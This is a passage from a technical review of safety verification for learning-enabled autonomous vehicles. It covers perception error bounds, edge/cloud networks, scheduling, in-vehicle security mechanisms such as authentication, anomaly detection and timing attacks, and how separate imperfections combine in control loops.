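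The region method made the sets 21% smaller in total for Mountain Car but only 0.5% smaller for the racing car, which hardly justifies running a genetic algorithm. The racing car's proven distance from the walls rose from about 20 cm to about 21 cm. A likely reason for the small gain is that every racing run started in nearly the same place with the same throttle and reached the corner at nearly the same time, so position and time carried much the same information. The region method should help more when a machine reaches a difficult place at unpredictable times, as most road cars do, but these tests don't include such a case.

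The racing car's controller caused a further difficulty. When the reachable set included some states where the controller would steer full left and others where it would steer full right, the software had to follow both branches. Geng and colleagues limited the number of branches by merging similar ones. With at most 25 branches, they could prove only that the car stayed at least 9 cm from the wall. Raising the limit to 100 increased this distance to 21 cm and took 109 hours of computing. A limit of 500 took 336 hours and gave no further improvement.

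### What the guarantee requires

The 95% applies to a whole run. In up to one run in 20, the error may exceed the bound at some point, and the calculated reachable sets may then be wrong. The proof doesn't rule out a crash in those runs, although the car won't necessarily crash. If a car repeated the five-second racing run continuously, the error could exceed the bound in one run every 100 seconds on average.

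That is far from what carmakers require of other parts. Ranjbar and colleagues list a failure probability of 10⁻⁸ per hour for the strictest grade in ISO 26262. Conformal prediction would need about 70 billion five-second runs to support a claim that strong. The comparison is loose, because ISO 26262 covers malfunctions rather than the ordinary errors of a working network. It still shows that recorded runs alone aren't enough for a road vehicle's safety case, however good the statistics are.

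The new runs must also resemble the recorded ones. Waite and colleagues trained the Mountain Car network on pictures with different levels of contrast, then recorded runs with blurred pictures. The blur was new to the network, so they describe this as a test under unfamiliar conditions, but the runs used to set the bound had the same blur as the runs used to test it. The result shows that engineers can calculate a valid bound for a network working outside its training conditions, provided they have recorded runs under the new conditions.

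The bound can stop holding if conditions change after the engineers set it. Suppose the largest error per run is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 cm in clear weather, so the 95% bound is about 9.5 cm. If fog then doubles every error, more than half of the runs exceed the bound. The method doesn't detect this, because the car doesn't normally know its true position and so can't check its own error.

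The guarantee is an average over all the conditions in the data, so including some foggy runs doesn't ensure that it holds in fog. If 4% of runs take place in fog, the bound could fail in every one of them and still hold in 95% of runs overall. An engineer who needs a guarantee for fog has to collect enough foggy runs to calculate a separate bound.

A new controller can also invalidate the bound, even if the network and camera stay the same, because it steers the car along different paths and the camera therefore takes different pictures. Waite and colleagues require all their runs to come from the controller they want to verify, and they leave other controllers and the move from simulation to a real machine to future work. When the parts are designed separately, a perception supplier could offer such a bound as its side of an assume-guarantee contract, but the bound would no longer be guaranteed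 to hold whenever the control team changed a gain. The bound also does not cover an attacker who deliberately creates pictures unlike any in the recorded runs.

### More accurate or more recent?

Larger networks are usually more accurate but slower, so a designer often has to choose between an accurate but outdated estimate and a rougher, more recent one. The usual tests of perception don't measure this tradeoff because they compare the network's output with the scene in the input image, ignoring any changes in the scene while the network was running.

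Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020), in *Towards Streaming Perception*, proposed a different test, which compares the true scene at every moment with the software's latest finished output. A slow network scores lower because the scene has changed by the time it finishes. Networks of intermediate speed and accuracy scored best, and predicting how objects would move during the computation raised their scores further.

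They also found that software can sometimes reduce delay by waiting for a newer picture. Suppose a camera takes a picture every 33 ms and a network needs 60 ms to process each one. When the network finishes its first picture, the newest one available is 27 ms old. If it starts on that one immediately, the picture will be 87 ms old when the result is ready. If it waits 6 ms for the next picture, the result will come 6 ms later but will be based on a picture that is only 60 ms old.

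The network's running time may be a small part of the delay. In the miniature car that Couto and colleagues measured in 2026, the network took about 2.5 of the 60 ms between camera and motor. A car at 72 km/h travels 1.2 m in 60 ms, and halving the network's running time would shorten that distance by about 2.5 cm.

### Two networks for one car

A car can also use both kinds of estimate. It can run a small network on its own computer (the edge) and send the same picture to a larger network on a remote computer (the cloud). In a 2025 simulation of this arrangement by Xu and colleagues, the small network had an error of 42.53% and took 0.02 s. The large one had an error of 21.08% and took 0.1 s, plus 0.1 s for transmission over a 5G link.

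The simulated F1Tenth car had to brake to a standstill. In the combined version, the controller applied a command based on the small network's estimate as soon as it was ready. When the large network's estimate arrived, the controller switched to a weighted average of the two commands, although the second came from an older picture. The researchers ran each version 500 times for 1.5 s and compared the car's speed with what it would have been with perfect estimates:

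| Estimates used | Average tracking error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Small network only | 113.57 | 44.44 |
| Large network only | 41.04 | 18.74 |
| Both | 27.38 | 13.20 |

Using both networks reduced the average error by a third compared with the large network alone and made the results more consistent. The large network's estimate is older but more accurate, so it corrects the worst mistakes in the small network's recent, rough estimate. The controller can use the small network's estimate until the large network's next one arrives.

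The numbers are hard to apply to a real car. The tracking error divides each difference in speed by the ideal speed, which approaches zero as the car stops, so tiny differences near the end can dominate the error. The reported value of 27.38 also cannot be converted into metres of stopping distance. The researchers chose the weighting by hand to minimize the same error they then reported, which favours the combined version. The test used a linear model and Gaussian estimation errors, so it left out the long runs of similar errors that real cameras produce.

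The simulation also applied the two error percentages to the state of the car itself, although they match the errors of networks that estimated the distance to objects in road scenes. It assumed the same transmission time for every picture, but on the miniature car's Wi-Fi link, the slowest command took about 70 times as long as a typical one.

Using both networks isn't always better. The researchers varied the delays and the spread of the errors:

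| Delay of small network | Typical error, small and large network | Large network alone was best | Both were best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 30% and 20% | Up to 30 ms | From 40 ms |
| 10 ms | 70% and 30% | Up to 50 ms | From 60 ms |
| 10 ms | 150% and 120% | Up to 190 ms | From 200 ms |
| 20 ms | 50% and 20% | Never | At every delay tested |

The last two columns give the delay of the large network. In the first row, at 20 ms, the large network alone had a tracking error of 21.36 and the combination 24.23. When the accurate estimate is nearly as recent as the rough one, mixing in the rough one only adds error. At 40 ms the large network's error about doubled, to 42.66, while the combination's stayed at 24.85. The small network alone was never the best choice.

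Xu and colleagues conclude that designers should use the large network alone for delays of up to nine sampling periods and both networks beyond ten. But the nine-period limit comes from the third row, where the typical errors are larger than the quantity being estimated. In the first two rows, using both networks became better after one or two periods, and in the fourth, the large network alone never performed best. A designer would do better to repeat the simulation with their own delays and errors than to rely on the rule.

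### Dividing one graphics processor

A car without a reliable connection has to run all its neural networks on board. If several networks share one graphics processor, making one larger leaves less room for the others. Xu and colleagues propose using the larger networks for the estimates whose errors most enlarge the reachable set.

The computation a network needs rises steeply with its accuracy. In one family of networks in the paper, the most accurate member needs 95 times as much computation as the least accurate, and raises accuracy on a standard set of images from 77.1% to 84.3%. Among the paper's networks for estimating distance, reducing the error from 42.53% to 21.08% takes 21 times as much computation. A system therefore rarely has enough computing power to use the best network for every state variable.

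Trying every allocation is slow because choosing one of eight networks for each of five state variables gives 32,768 combinations, and each needs its own reachable set. One of the team's shortcuts gives each variable a sensitivity score. It adds a small estimation error to one variable at a time and calculates how much this increases the largest singular value of the loop's matrix, the greatest factor by which one period can stretch any state. Among the allocations that fit the budget, it then chooses the one with the smallest sum of error times sensitivity, and only that allocation needs a reachable set.

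The researchers tested the idea in a simulator of the F1Tenth car. Three networks used laser measurements to estimate the width of the track, the car's sideways position and its heading. The scores were 5.62 for both width and position and 5.28 for heading. The networks came in small (24 kB), medium (66 kB) and large (192 kB) versions, and the researchers tried three allocations at each total size. The car drove for 12 seconds from each of 21 combinations of starting position and heading. It was meant to stay in the middle of the track, whose width varied from 1 to 8 m.

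| Total size | Best allocation | Average deviation | Worst allocation | Average deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 408 kB | Large for width and position, small for heading | 0.0518 | Large for width and heading, small for position | 0.0736 |
| 324 kB | Large for width, medium for the others | 0.0582 | Large for heading, medium for the others | 0.0863 |
| 240 kB | Large for width, small for the others | 0.0625 | Large for heading, small for the others | 0.0746 |
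| 114 kB | Medium for width, small for the others | 0.0531 | Medium for heading, small for the others | 0.1494 |

Allocation clearly affects deviation, which at 114 kB was almost three times as large under the worst allocation as under the best. The best allocation at each memory size is also consistent with the sensitivity scores, which rank heading last.

The sensitivity scores may not explain this result, though. They differ by only 6%, and width and position have the same score, yet at 240 kB the car strayed less with the large network on width (0.0625) than on position (0.0716). A simpler explanation is that the small width network was by far the least accurate of the three, so enlarging it removed the most error. At every size, the best allocation is the one with the smallest sum of the three networks' typical errors (the square roots of their published mean squared errors), which can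 be calculated without the scores. That sum mixes distances with angles and has no theoretical basis, so it would be a poor general rule. But a convincing test of the scores would need a system in which they differ widely.

Neither calculation explains the last row. The best 114 kB allocation beat everything at 240 and 324 kB, and all but one of the allocations at 408 kB. Replacing its medium network for estimating width with the large one reduced the mean squared error in width from 0.2270 to 0.0247, but the car strayed farther, 0.0625 instead of 0.0531. Chance may be part of the reason, as there were only 21 starting positions. Errors may also have cancelled. A controller finds the middle of the track by comparing the car's distance from one wall with half the track's width, so if both estimates are too high, the errors partly offset each other. Making only one estimate more accurate would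 then make the steering worse.

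## Can a security mechanism make the system less safe?

A security mechanism can make the system less safe in several ways. It competes with the controller for processor time, as neural networks do, so it can delay the controller's commands. A false alarm can trigger a response that does more harm than an attack would have done. Engineers may also rely on a measurement because it is authentic, even though it is false. But Bertino and Nadjm-Tehrani (2025) point out in *Smart Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* that a lack of security can also harm safety, and a well-known demonstration with a Jeep showed this.

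### The case for security

In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek remotely took control of critical functions of an unaltered 2014 Jeep Cherokee, a case outlined in *Butterfly Attack* (Mahfouzi, Aminifar and colleagues, 2019). The car's entertainment system was not directly connected to the network that carries steering and braking messages, but it could exchange data with a component that was. Once the researchers controlled that component, the other control units acted on its messages as if they were genuine.

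Those control units were working as designed. Their designers had assumed that only legitimate senders could reach the network, and nothing on the network checked whether a sender was legitimate.

Message authentication could have helped, depending on which units held the keys. If every unit on a network shares one key, a compromised unit can produce a valid code for any message, including a steering command. If each type of message has its own key, a compromised entertainment component can't forge steering commands, because it doesn't need the steering key and wouldn't be given it. But the car then has many more keys to store and distribute.

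A safety proof that assumes messages are genuine no longer applies once somebody forges one. In this important respect, the slogan "If it ain't secure, it ain't safe" from Esteves-Veríssimo's (2026) slides *Why are we still far from safe and secure autonomous vehicles?* is right. It doesn't follow that every extra security mechanism makes a car safer. The slides also cite the Uber and Cruise crashes, but neither involved an attacker, so better security would not have prevented them.

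### Protection takes time and space

Ranjbar and colleagues report that LATTE, an anomaly detector for vehicle networks, takes 193 microseconds to check its input, which they describe as fast enough for real-time use. If a car's network carried 1,000 messages a second and the detector checked each one, it would take up about 19% of one processor's time.

Whether the processor has time to run the detector depends on its other tasks. In the earlier three-task example, a controller, a perception neural network and message authentication used 82% of a processor. Adding the detector brings the total to just over 101%, so no scheduling method can meet every deadline. If the detector has the highest priority and the perception network the lowest, the network finishes its first image after nearly 29 ms instead of 18. It misses its 25 ms deadline and falls further behind from then on.

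A carmaker could add a processor or find a lighter detector. TENET runs 48.1% faster than an earlier detector called INDRA, with 94.6% fewer parameters and a slightly higher detection rate. Comparisons like this need to use the kind of computer that will be in the car. *ECoLAD* (2026), a study with authors at Mercedes-Benz, found that the ranking of anomaly detectors can change when they have less computing power and fewer processor threads. It discards the detectors that can't keep up, then ranks the rest by how well they detect anomalies. The study tested detectors that look for faults in vehicle data, not for intruders, but intrusion detectors should have the same problem.

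Authentication codes also take up room on the network. A message on a basic Controller Area Network (CAN), the most common network inside cars, carries only 64 bits of data. A 32-bit code would take up half of that, and splitting the data over several messages slows transmission. *Relaxing Integrity Requirements for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jovanov and Pajic, 2017) gives an example with two sensors that share a network. Their messages fit without codes, or with a code on every other message, but not with a code on every message.

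Some methods also make the receiver wait. *Cross-Layer Design of Automotive Systems* (2020) describes one for networks that give each sender fixed time slots. The sender releases the key some time after the message, and the receiver can't check the message until the key arrives. A wait of one control period slows the loop as much as a camera estimate that arrives one period late. The paper also warns that settling the security design before the software design often leads to a system that can't work. Adding security at the end can cause a similar problem, because the other parts may already have used up the processor time and network capacity.

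The strongest protection can require the most hardware and time. Esteves-Veríssimo proposes running copies of a critical program on several different computers, which must agree on every decision. Tolerating one compromised copy takes four copies in general, or three with some trusted hardware, and the copies need time to exchange votes.

### When the alarm is false

According to Ranjbar and colleagues, INDRA detected more than 80% of many kinds of attack, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. That sounds good, but a rate of 1% at 1,000 messages a second means ten false alarms a second, or 36,000 an hour. To have only one in 1,000 hours of driving, the detector could be wrong about no more than one message in 3.6 billion. (INDRA scores sequences of messages, so the number of decisions per second may be lower.)

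The car could ignore isolated alarms and respond only to a run of them, for example five in a row. If false alarms were independent, five in a row would occur about once in 116 days of continuous driving. But false alarms probably cluster, because an event such as a hard swerve to avoid a child produces unusual network traffic for as long as it lasts. The car may therefore be most likely to mistake its own behaviour for an attack during an emergency manoeuvre, when interfering is especially dangerous.

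Waiting for more alarms also uses up the time available for a response. ISO 26262 defines a fault-tolerant time interval, which is how long a fault can be present before it creates a hazard. *A Multilayered Security Infrastructure for Connected Vehicles* (2023) applies this interval to attacks and notes that it ranges from a few milliseconds to seconds. Detection and response must together fit within the interval. For example, if the interval is 20 ms and switching to a backup controller takes 16 ms, the detector has 4 ms, or four messages at the assumed rate, so a rule that needs five alarms would be too slow.

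When a car's detector flags a possible attack, the mildest response is to discard the suspicious message, which affects the controller in the same way as a missed deadline. Suppose the detector wrongly discards 1% of the commands in a loop that sends 100 a second. Even if these errors are independent, it will discard three in a row about every 2.8 hours. That would exceed the limit of two consecutive misses that the one-number loop needed earlier.

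Stopping the car is a stronger response, but its safety depends on where the car is, since stopping in the fast lane creates a new hazard. The risk from an attack also depends on location. Hamad and Steinhorst (2023), in *Security Challenges in Autonomous Systems Design*, give the example of an attack on satellite navigation, which matters much less in a car park than on a highway. They criticize current risk assessment because it mostly takes place during design and ignores what the vehicle is doing at the time of an attack. Manufacturers have security centres where experts study attacks, but these can take days or weeks to resolve an incident, and a moving car may have lost its connection to them. Hamad and Steinhorst therefore want each car to assess the risk and choose a response itself.

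Having a program choose the response would make the response more flexible but harder to verify, because the program could also be wrong. A fixed response is easier to test but isn't necessarily safe. A Cruise taxi in San Francisco was following a programmed response when it pulled over with a woman underneath it.

Even a correct response takes time to work. *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (2022) models an attack that crashes the controller of a car following another car. In the worst case, the crash lasts two control steps and recovery takes two more. The car must then run normally for at least four steps to regain enough distance to withstand a second attack. In the one-number loop, four periods without commands multiply the state by 2.07, so the state must be below 0.72 when the attack begins to stay within the safety limit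 of 1.5. A designer who relies on recovery therefore has to reserve part of the safety margin during normal operation.

### Authentic but false

Authentication can't show that a sensor's reading is correct. Civil satellite-navigation signals are weak, and receivers generally can't verify their source. If someone broadcasts counterfeit signals (spoofing), the receiver calculates a wrong position and sends it over the car's network with a valid authentication code.

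In the one-number loop, a steady false offset of 1 in the estimate moves the machine 1.57 from its target, past the limit of 1.5, even if every message is authentic and on time. A 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, cited by Ranjbar and colleagues, found that spoofing can quickly take a self-driving car off course under certain driving conditions. Other sensors don't always prevent this.

The best defence is to compare the position with independent evidence. A receiver can use several satellite systems, such as GPS and Galileo, and reject a result if they disagree. The car can check its position against lane markings and landmarks its camera sees. It can also reject physically impossible movements, such as a sideways jump of 2 m within a hundredth of a second. A slow drift may still escape these checks. The checks can also reject good measurements, for example where tall buildings disturb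 the signals or roadworks have moved the lane markings. The car then has to choose how to respond to another false alarm.

Messages between vehicles have the same weakness. Hamad and Steinhorst imagine several self-driving cars at an intersection, each trying to cross first. A real car with a valid key could send false information to gain an advantage, and digital signatures wouldn't prevent this. Ranjbar and colleagues note that an attacker with many valid identities could report a traffic jam made up of cars that don't exist.

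The computers in a car synchronize their clocks by exchanging messages. An attacker who delays some of these messages can make a clock wrong without changing their content, so authentication still succeeds. A controller that uses time stamps to compensate for delays in camera images may then misjudge how old the images are. At 72 km/h, an error of 50 ms in an image's age corresponds to one metre of travel.

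### Predictable schedules

Control engineers prefer a schedule that repeats exactly, because it keeps the delay between measurement and command the same in every period. But anyone who can observe such a schedule can predict when a given task will run, and some attacks depend on that prediction.

TaskShuffler, which Yoon and colleagues published in 2016, randomizes the order of tasks while still letting each one meet its deadline. Its successor, *TaskShuffler++* (2019), measures the benefit by min-entropy, which is −log₂ p, where p is the probability that an attacker's best guess of the running task is correct. Min-entropy is 0 for a fully predictable schedule, 1 if the best guess is right half the time, and 2 if it is right a quarter of the time.

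Making a schedule less predictable can make a system less safe. Nasri and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls and Vulnerabilities of Schedule Randomization*, compared randomized schedules with ordinary fixed-priority ones and found that randomization often brought no benefit and sometimes made attacks more successful. For example, if a fixed schedule never runs an untrusted task directly after the control task, an attack that needs this order can't work, but a random schedule will eventually produce that order. Min-entropy doesn't capture this risk because it only measures how hard the schedule is to guess.

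Randomization also makes delays vary, and the Butterfly Attack shows why this matters. Mahfouzi and colleagues simulated an electric car's motor controller, which shares a processor with a less critical task that calculates the car's position. The positioning task has priority and takes 10 ms in every 15, while the motor controller takes 5 ms in every 30. The controller always waits for the positioning task, so its command is ready exactly 15 ms after each of its periods starts.

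For this motor, the controller is certain to be stable if

L + 1.13J ≤ 15.06

where L is the shortest delay in milliseconds and J, the jitter, is the difference between the longest delay and the shortest. With L = 15 and J = 0, the motor just passes.

If the positioning task runs only once every 60 ms, the motor controller has less competition, and every second command is ready after 5 ms instead of 15. The average delay falls by a third, but L is now 5 and J is 10, so the left side of the condition comes to 16.3, and the simulated motor became unstable. In a second simulation, a similar change in timing made a small drone unstable, and in a variant the drone ended up far from its destination.

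The attacker in this work can influence the timing of the less critical task from outside but can't tamper with the controller, the scheduler or the processor. No task ever exceeds its allotted time, so a monitor that checks for overruns would not detect the attack.

*Who's Afraid of Butterflies?* (Baruah, Ekberg and colleagues, 2023) traces the weakness to the analysis done before the system runs, which assumes that every task starts at exactly regular intervals. It recommends assuming only a minimum interval between starts. The positioning task may then be absent at any time, so the motor controller's shortest delay is its own run time of 5 ms. Engineers calculate a left side of 16.3 during design and know that they need a different controller or schedule. However, this cautious analysis may also reject systems that would have worked.

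The researchers also tried to reproduce the effect on real machines and mostly failed. On a small ground vehicle, the attack raised the average error in sideways acceleration by 6.3%, from 0.00223 to 0.00237 m/s². The vehicle stayed on its path, even when they added a delay variation of a third of a period directly to the control task. On a drone, the attack had hardly any effect. One reason is that the drone's navigation task used too little processor time to disturb the other tasks much. It ran for about 0.06 ms in every 20 ms, whereas the 2019 simulation had assumed 4 ms in every 5 ms.

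These tests are good evidence about two lightly loaded machines but weaker evidence about cars, because the original paper named no hardware for its motor example and the ground vehicle was only a substitute. Baruah and colleagues call a car computer that runs so many functions "futuristic", while Mahfouzi and colleagues, one of whom worked at General Motors, call it a current trend. If carmakers keep moving functions onto shared computers, the conditions in the simulation will become more realistic.

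For this motor, there is also a simple fix. If the computer holds every command until 15 ms after the start of the period, L stays at 15 and J at 0 whatever the positioning task does. (Logical Execution Time would hold it for the full 30 ms, which is too long for this controller.)

If a random scheduler sometimes let the motor controller run first, both tasks would still meet their deadlines, but the command would be ready anywhere from 5 to 15 ms after the start, the same jitter that failed the test above. A defence against timing attacks could therefore introduce the variation that the Butterfly Attack depends on, unless the computer releases its commands at fixed times.

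### Choosing keys and schedules together

SEDAN, which Kukkala, Pasricha and Bradley published in 2020, chooses security settings and schedules together. During design, it assigns tasks to the car's computers, packs the signals they exchange into messages, and requires more security for messages that are more critical under ISO 26262. A search procedure then chooses the key lengths. While the car is running, SEDAN distributes the keys, encrypts and authenticates messages with fast ciphers, and schedules them according to the plan made during design.

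Longer keys take more computation. AES, a widely used cipher, scrambles each block of data in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and 14 rounds, or 40% more, with a 256-bit key. SEDAN can use the longer key where the schedule leaves enough time for it.

Ranjbar and colleagues, who include Pasricha, one of SEDAN's designers, report that SEDAN met all safety-critical deadlines and provided better security than earlier methods in tests with data derived from a Chevrolet Camaro. SEDAN usefully addresses the danger that cryptography will make control tasks late. But it takes the deadlines as given, so it doesn't calculate how far the car would stray during an attack. A longer key also doesn't help if the attacker controls a unit that legitimately holds it.

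### Authenticating only some messages

Jovanov and Pajic ask how much harm an attacker can do if the sensors authenticate only some of their measurements. Their system estimates its state with a Kalman filter, which predicts each measurement from its previous estimate and then corrects the estimate. A detector raises an alarm if the measurements differ too much from the predictions. An attacker who alters the measurements slightly at every step may be able to move the estimate far from the truth without triggering an alarm, because the predictions drift along with the estimate. An authenticated measurement exposes the accumulated error because it differs from the drifted prediction.

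The one-number machine shows how this works. Suppose that its filter corrects each prediction by half the difference between measurement and prediction, and that the detector notices if an attack changes this difference by more than 0.1. If Δe is the error that the attack has added to the estimate and Δz is the change in the difference, the equations in the paper reduce to

Δe[k+1] = 1.2Δe[k] − 0.5Δz[k+1]

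The attacker can choose any Δz between −0.1 and 0.1, so the hidden error can grow by 20% plus 0.05 each period. At an authenticated measurement, the attacker cannot choose Δz, which equals 1.2Δe[k]. The attack goes unnoticed there only if the error is already below about 0.083, so the attacker has to stop increasing the error early enough to bring it back down.

| Authenticated measurements | Largest hidden error | Deviation is at most |
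|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | No limit |
| Every tenth | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Every fourth | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| All | 0 | 0 |

In this example, authenticating one measurement in ten removes most of the danger, and increasing that to one in four helps much less. Similarly, in *Integrating Security in Resource-Constrained Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018), authenticating every fourth measurement greatly reduced the possible error without eliminating it. In three automotive case studies, Jovanov and Pajic found that control remained satisfactory with fewer than 10% of messages authenticated. *Attack-Resilient State Estimation with Intermittent Data Authentication* (2020) extends the idea by letting each sensor authenticate at its own times, so engineers can authenticate the most important sensors more often.

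Jovanov and Pajic assume an attacker who knows how the machine, the filter and the detector work, can alter measurements from any sensor, and knows which measurements will be authenticated. The attacker lacks only the secret keys. But the proof covers only linear systems and tampering on the network between sensor and filter. It doesn't cover counterfeit satellite signals, which mislead the sensor before it computes its authentication code, or forged commands to the motor.

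The bound also assumes that the attacker wants to stay hidden indefinitely. An attacker who wants to cause a single crash may not care about being caught afterwards, and so only needs to stay hidden until the next authenticated measurement. If one in ten measurements is authenticated, the hidden error in the example can reach 1.04, and the machine can be 1.16 from its intended path when the alarm sounds. If recovery then takes four periods without commands, the deviation grows to 2.4.

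Ranjbar and colleagues (2026) go further and propose authenticating or monitoring only some messages, or parts of them, and calculating exactly how much protection is needed to keep the machine's path within its safety limit during an attack. They assume the attacker can affect only what is unprotected, but they don't say that the attacker has to avoid detection. They present the proposal as an open problem, with no proof or experiment. A solution would be more useful than a limit on the estimation error because it would concern where the machine actually goes.

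The proposal needs some further restriction on the attacker, since an unprotected message could otherwise contain any value. Ranjbar and colleagues also describe a 2025 controller by Bonab and Sargolzaei for cars that follow each other closely. It stays stable under continuing attack, but only if the false data are limited in size. A detector that discards implausible measurements could provide such a limit, but it would also raise some false alarms.

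Suppose the one-number machine starts on target, the detector discards any measurement that would trigger it, and recovery takes four periods without commands. The deviation could reach 1.87 if every ninth measurement is authenticated, but only 1.42, within the limit of 1.5, if every eighth is. The same calculation for a real car would have to include several state variables, a nonlinear model, and the missed deadlines and perception errors that occur even without an attack.

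## Can imperfections that are harmless alone cause a failure together?

They can, and combining two earlier results for the one-number loop gives an example. Suppose the control task repeatedly misses two deadlines and then meets one, and the command is zero after each miss. The state then peaks at 1.44, and each three-period cycle multiplies it by 0.936. If instead every command arrives on time but every estimate is 20% too low, each period multiplies the state by 0.76. The machine stays within its safety limit of 1.5 in both cases.

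When both happen at once, each cycle multiplies the state by 1.2 × 1.2 × 0.76, or about 1.094. The state goes from 1 to 1.2, 1.44, 1.09, 1.31 and 1.58. It passes the safety limit at the fifth step and keeps growing from one cycle to the next.

Both imperfections reduce the same stability margin. Two misses enlarge the state by a factor of 1.44, so the one command that arrives must multiply it by less than 1/1.44, or 0.694, to undo the growth. With an exact estimate, the command multiplies it by 0.65, only slightly below that limit. An estimate 9% too low raises the multiplier above the limit and makes the loop unstable.

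### The harmful direction can reverse

A cautious engineer might respond by adjusting the perception software so that it errs on the high side. This would help with the missed deadlines, but it would do harm if the estimates arrived late. If each estimate is two periods old and too high by a fraction p, the loop becomes

x[k+1] = 1.2x[k] − 0.55(1 + p)x[k−2]

With exact estimates (p = 0), the state swings back and forth, and the swings shrink by about 1% a period. With estimates 20% too high, every outdated correction is stronger, so the swings grow by about 4.5% a period and the machine passes the safety limit on the opposite side at the seventh step. With estimates 20% too low, the swings shrink by about 7% a period, so these estimates work better than exact ones.

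| Commands | Estimates | Factor per period | Within the limit of 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 20% too low | 0.76 | Yes |
| On time | 20% too high | 0.54 | Yes |
| Two misses, then a hit | Exact | 0.98 | Yes |
| Two misses, then a hit | 20% too low | 1.03 | No |
| Two misses, then a hit | 20% too high | 0.92 | Yes |
| On time | Exact, two periods late | 0.99 | Yes |
| On time | 20% too low, two periods late | 0.93 | Yes |
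| On time | 20% too high, two periods late | 1.045 | No |

Testing each part separately therefore can't show whether the machine is safe. A perception team testing its network with up-to-date pictures would find that high estimates make the loop settle faster. A scheduling team testing with exact estimates would find that the machine tolerates two misses in a row. Both findings are correct, but neither predicts the failures in the table.

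The scheduler can even affect whether the controller's usual assumption about perception holds. According to *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, control design commonly assumes that the estimator is at least asymptotically correct, meaning that its error approaches zero over time. An estimate that is always 20% too low meets this assumption when commands arrive on time, because the error is proportional to the state and shrinks with it. If the task misses two of every three deadlines, the state grows, and so does the error.

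*System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) concludes that engineers can study a learned component's effect on safety only within its system. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues propose analysing both the component and the whole system. They also ask the harder question of how guarantees for the parts might combine into one for the whole.

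### When small imperfections can be ignored

Engineers can ignore a small imperfection if the loop has enough reserve for it on top of everything else that may go wrong. For the one-number loop, the reserve depends on how many deadlines the task may miss in a row:

| Misses allowed in a row | Largest underestimate the loop tolerates |
|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| One | 33% |
| Two | 8% |
| Three | None |

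An estimate that is 2% too low is not a concern if the task never misses two deadlines in a row, but it uses up a quarter of the tolerance if the task may miss two.

The effects of some imperfections just add together. A gust of wind pushes the state without changing how the loop responds, and so does an estimation error that doesn't depend on the state. In a linear loop with fixed timing, the combined deviation is at most the sum of the separate ones, so a designer can give each imperfection a share of the safety margin.

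Missed deadlines, delays and percentage errors change how the loop responds and can magnify effects that would otherwise add up. If the task meets every deadline, an estimation error of up to 0.1 moves the one-number machine at most 0.157 from its target. If the task misses two of every three deadlines, the same error can move it 1.24, almost eight times as far.

### The small-gain condition

One classic test lets each team summarize its part in two numbers. Let D be the machine's largest distance from its target over some stretch of time, and E the largest estimation error over the same stretch. The control team calculates

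D ≤ d₀ + γ₁E

where d₀ is the effect of the starting position and γ₁, the gain, gives how much deviation each unit of estimation error can cause. The perception team measures

E ≤ e₀ + γ₂D

where e₀ is the error on target and γ₂ gives how much the error grows as the machine strays. Putting one inequality into the other gives

D ≤ (d₀ + γ₁e₀) / (1 − γ₁γ₂), provided that γ₁γ₂ < 1

The proviso is the small-gain condition, which requires an error to shrink each time it travels around the loop. The two teams don't have to show each other their designs.

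For the one-number loop, γ₁ is 0.55/(1 − 0.65), or 1.57, so the condition holds when γ₂ is below about 0.64. This is almost exactly the true limit for underestimates. But the loop without delays would stay stable with estimates up to 300% too high, and the condition allows only 64% because it depends only on an error's size, not its direction.

The bound on distance is also conservative. If the perception error is at most 0.05 plus 20% of the state, the state never exceeds its starting value of 1, but the formula gives a maximum distance of 1.57, which is over the safety limit.

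Missed deadlines are the clearest example of the condition being too cautious. A miss produces a command of zero, which the controller would also compute from an estimate of zero, so a miss has the same effect as an estimate that is 100% too low. That is above the 64% limit, so the condition fails even for a task that misses one deadline in a thousand, although the real loop is stable when the task misses two of every three. Engineers can get a better answer by calculating the gains over several periods at a time, but the control team then needs to know the pattern of misses instead of a single number about the scheduler.

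### Contracts and circular reasoning

An assume-guarantee contract can include this kind of detail. It states that a part will satisfy one property if its surroundings satisfy another. *Compositional Set Invariance in Network Systems with Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2018) treats the contract as a logical implication from assumption to guarantee. In *Compositional Synthesis for Linear Systems via Convex Optimization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2022), a control contract's assumption lists the disturbances that may occur at each step, and its guarantee lists the states and commands that may result.

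Contracts for the one-number loop, which starts at 1, could look like this:

| Part | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The state is within 1.5 of the target | Each estimate is within 8% of the true state |
| Scheduler | No task exceeds its stated run time | The control task misses at most two deadlines in a row |
| Controller | Estimates are within 8%, with at most two misses in a row | The state stays within 1.44 of the target |

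The perception contract assumes that the controller keeps the machine near its target, and the controller's contract assumes that the estimates are good. Because each contract assumes what the other guarantees, both can hold while the machine is in danger. For example, a car may have ended up in a field, where its camera can't find any lane markings. The perception contract's assumption is then false, so the contract allows any estimate. With a bad estimate, the controller's assumption is also false, so its contract allows the car to stay in the field.

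Because each part's guarantee relies on the other's, the reasoning is circular without a further argument, usually induction over time. The machine starts within its limits. Each estimate depends on the current state, and the next state depends on the current estimate, so neither part can be the first to break its guarantee.

The induction works if its hypothesis includes the number of misses since the last hit, with the state at most 1 after a hit, 1.2 after one miss and 1.44 after two. A single bound of 1.44 isn't enough, because one more miss could take the state to 1.73. After two misses the next command must arrive, and even with an estimate 8% too low, that command multiplies the state by 0.694, which brings it back to 1 or less.

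*Know the Unknowns* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes the same kind of argument for nonlinear machines with weakly-hard constraints. The researchers look for a set of starting states from which the machine stays safe for a fixed number of periods and ends up back in the set. If such a set exists, the argument can repeat forever.

### What a taxiing aircraft needs from its camera

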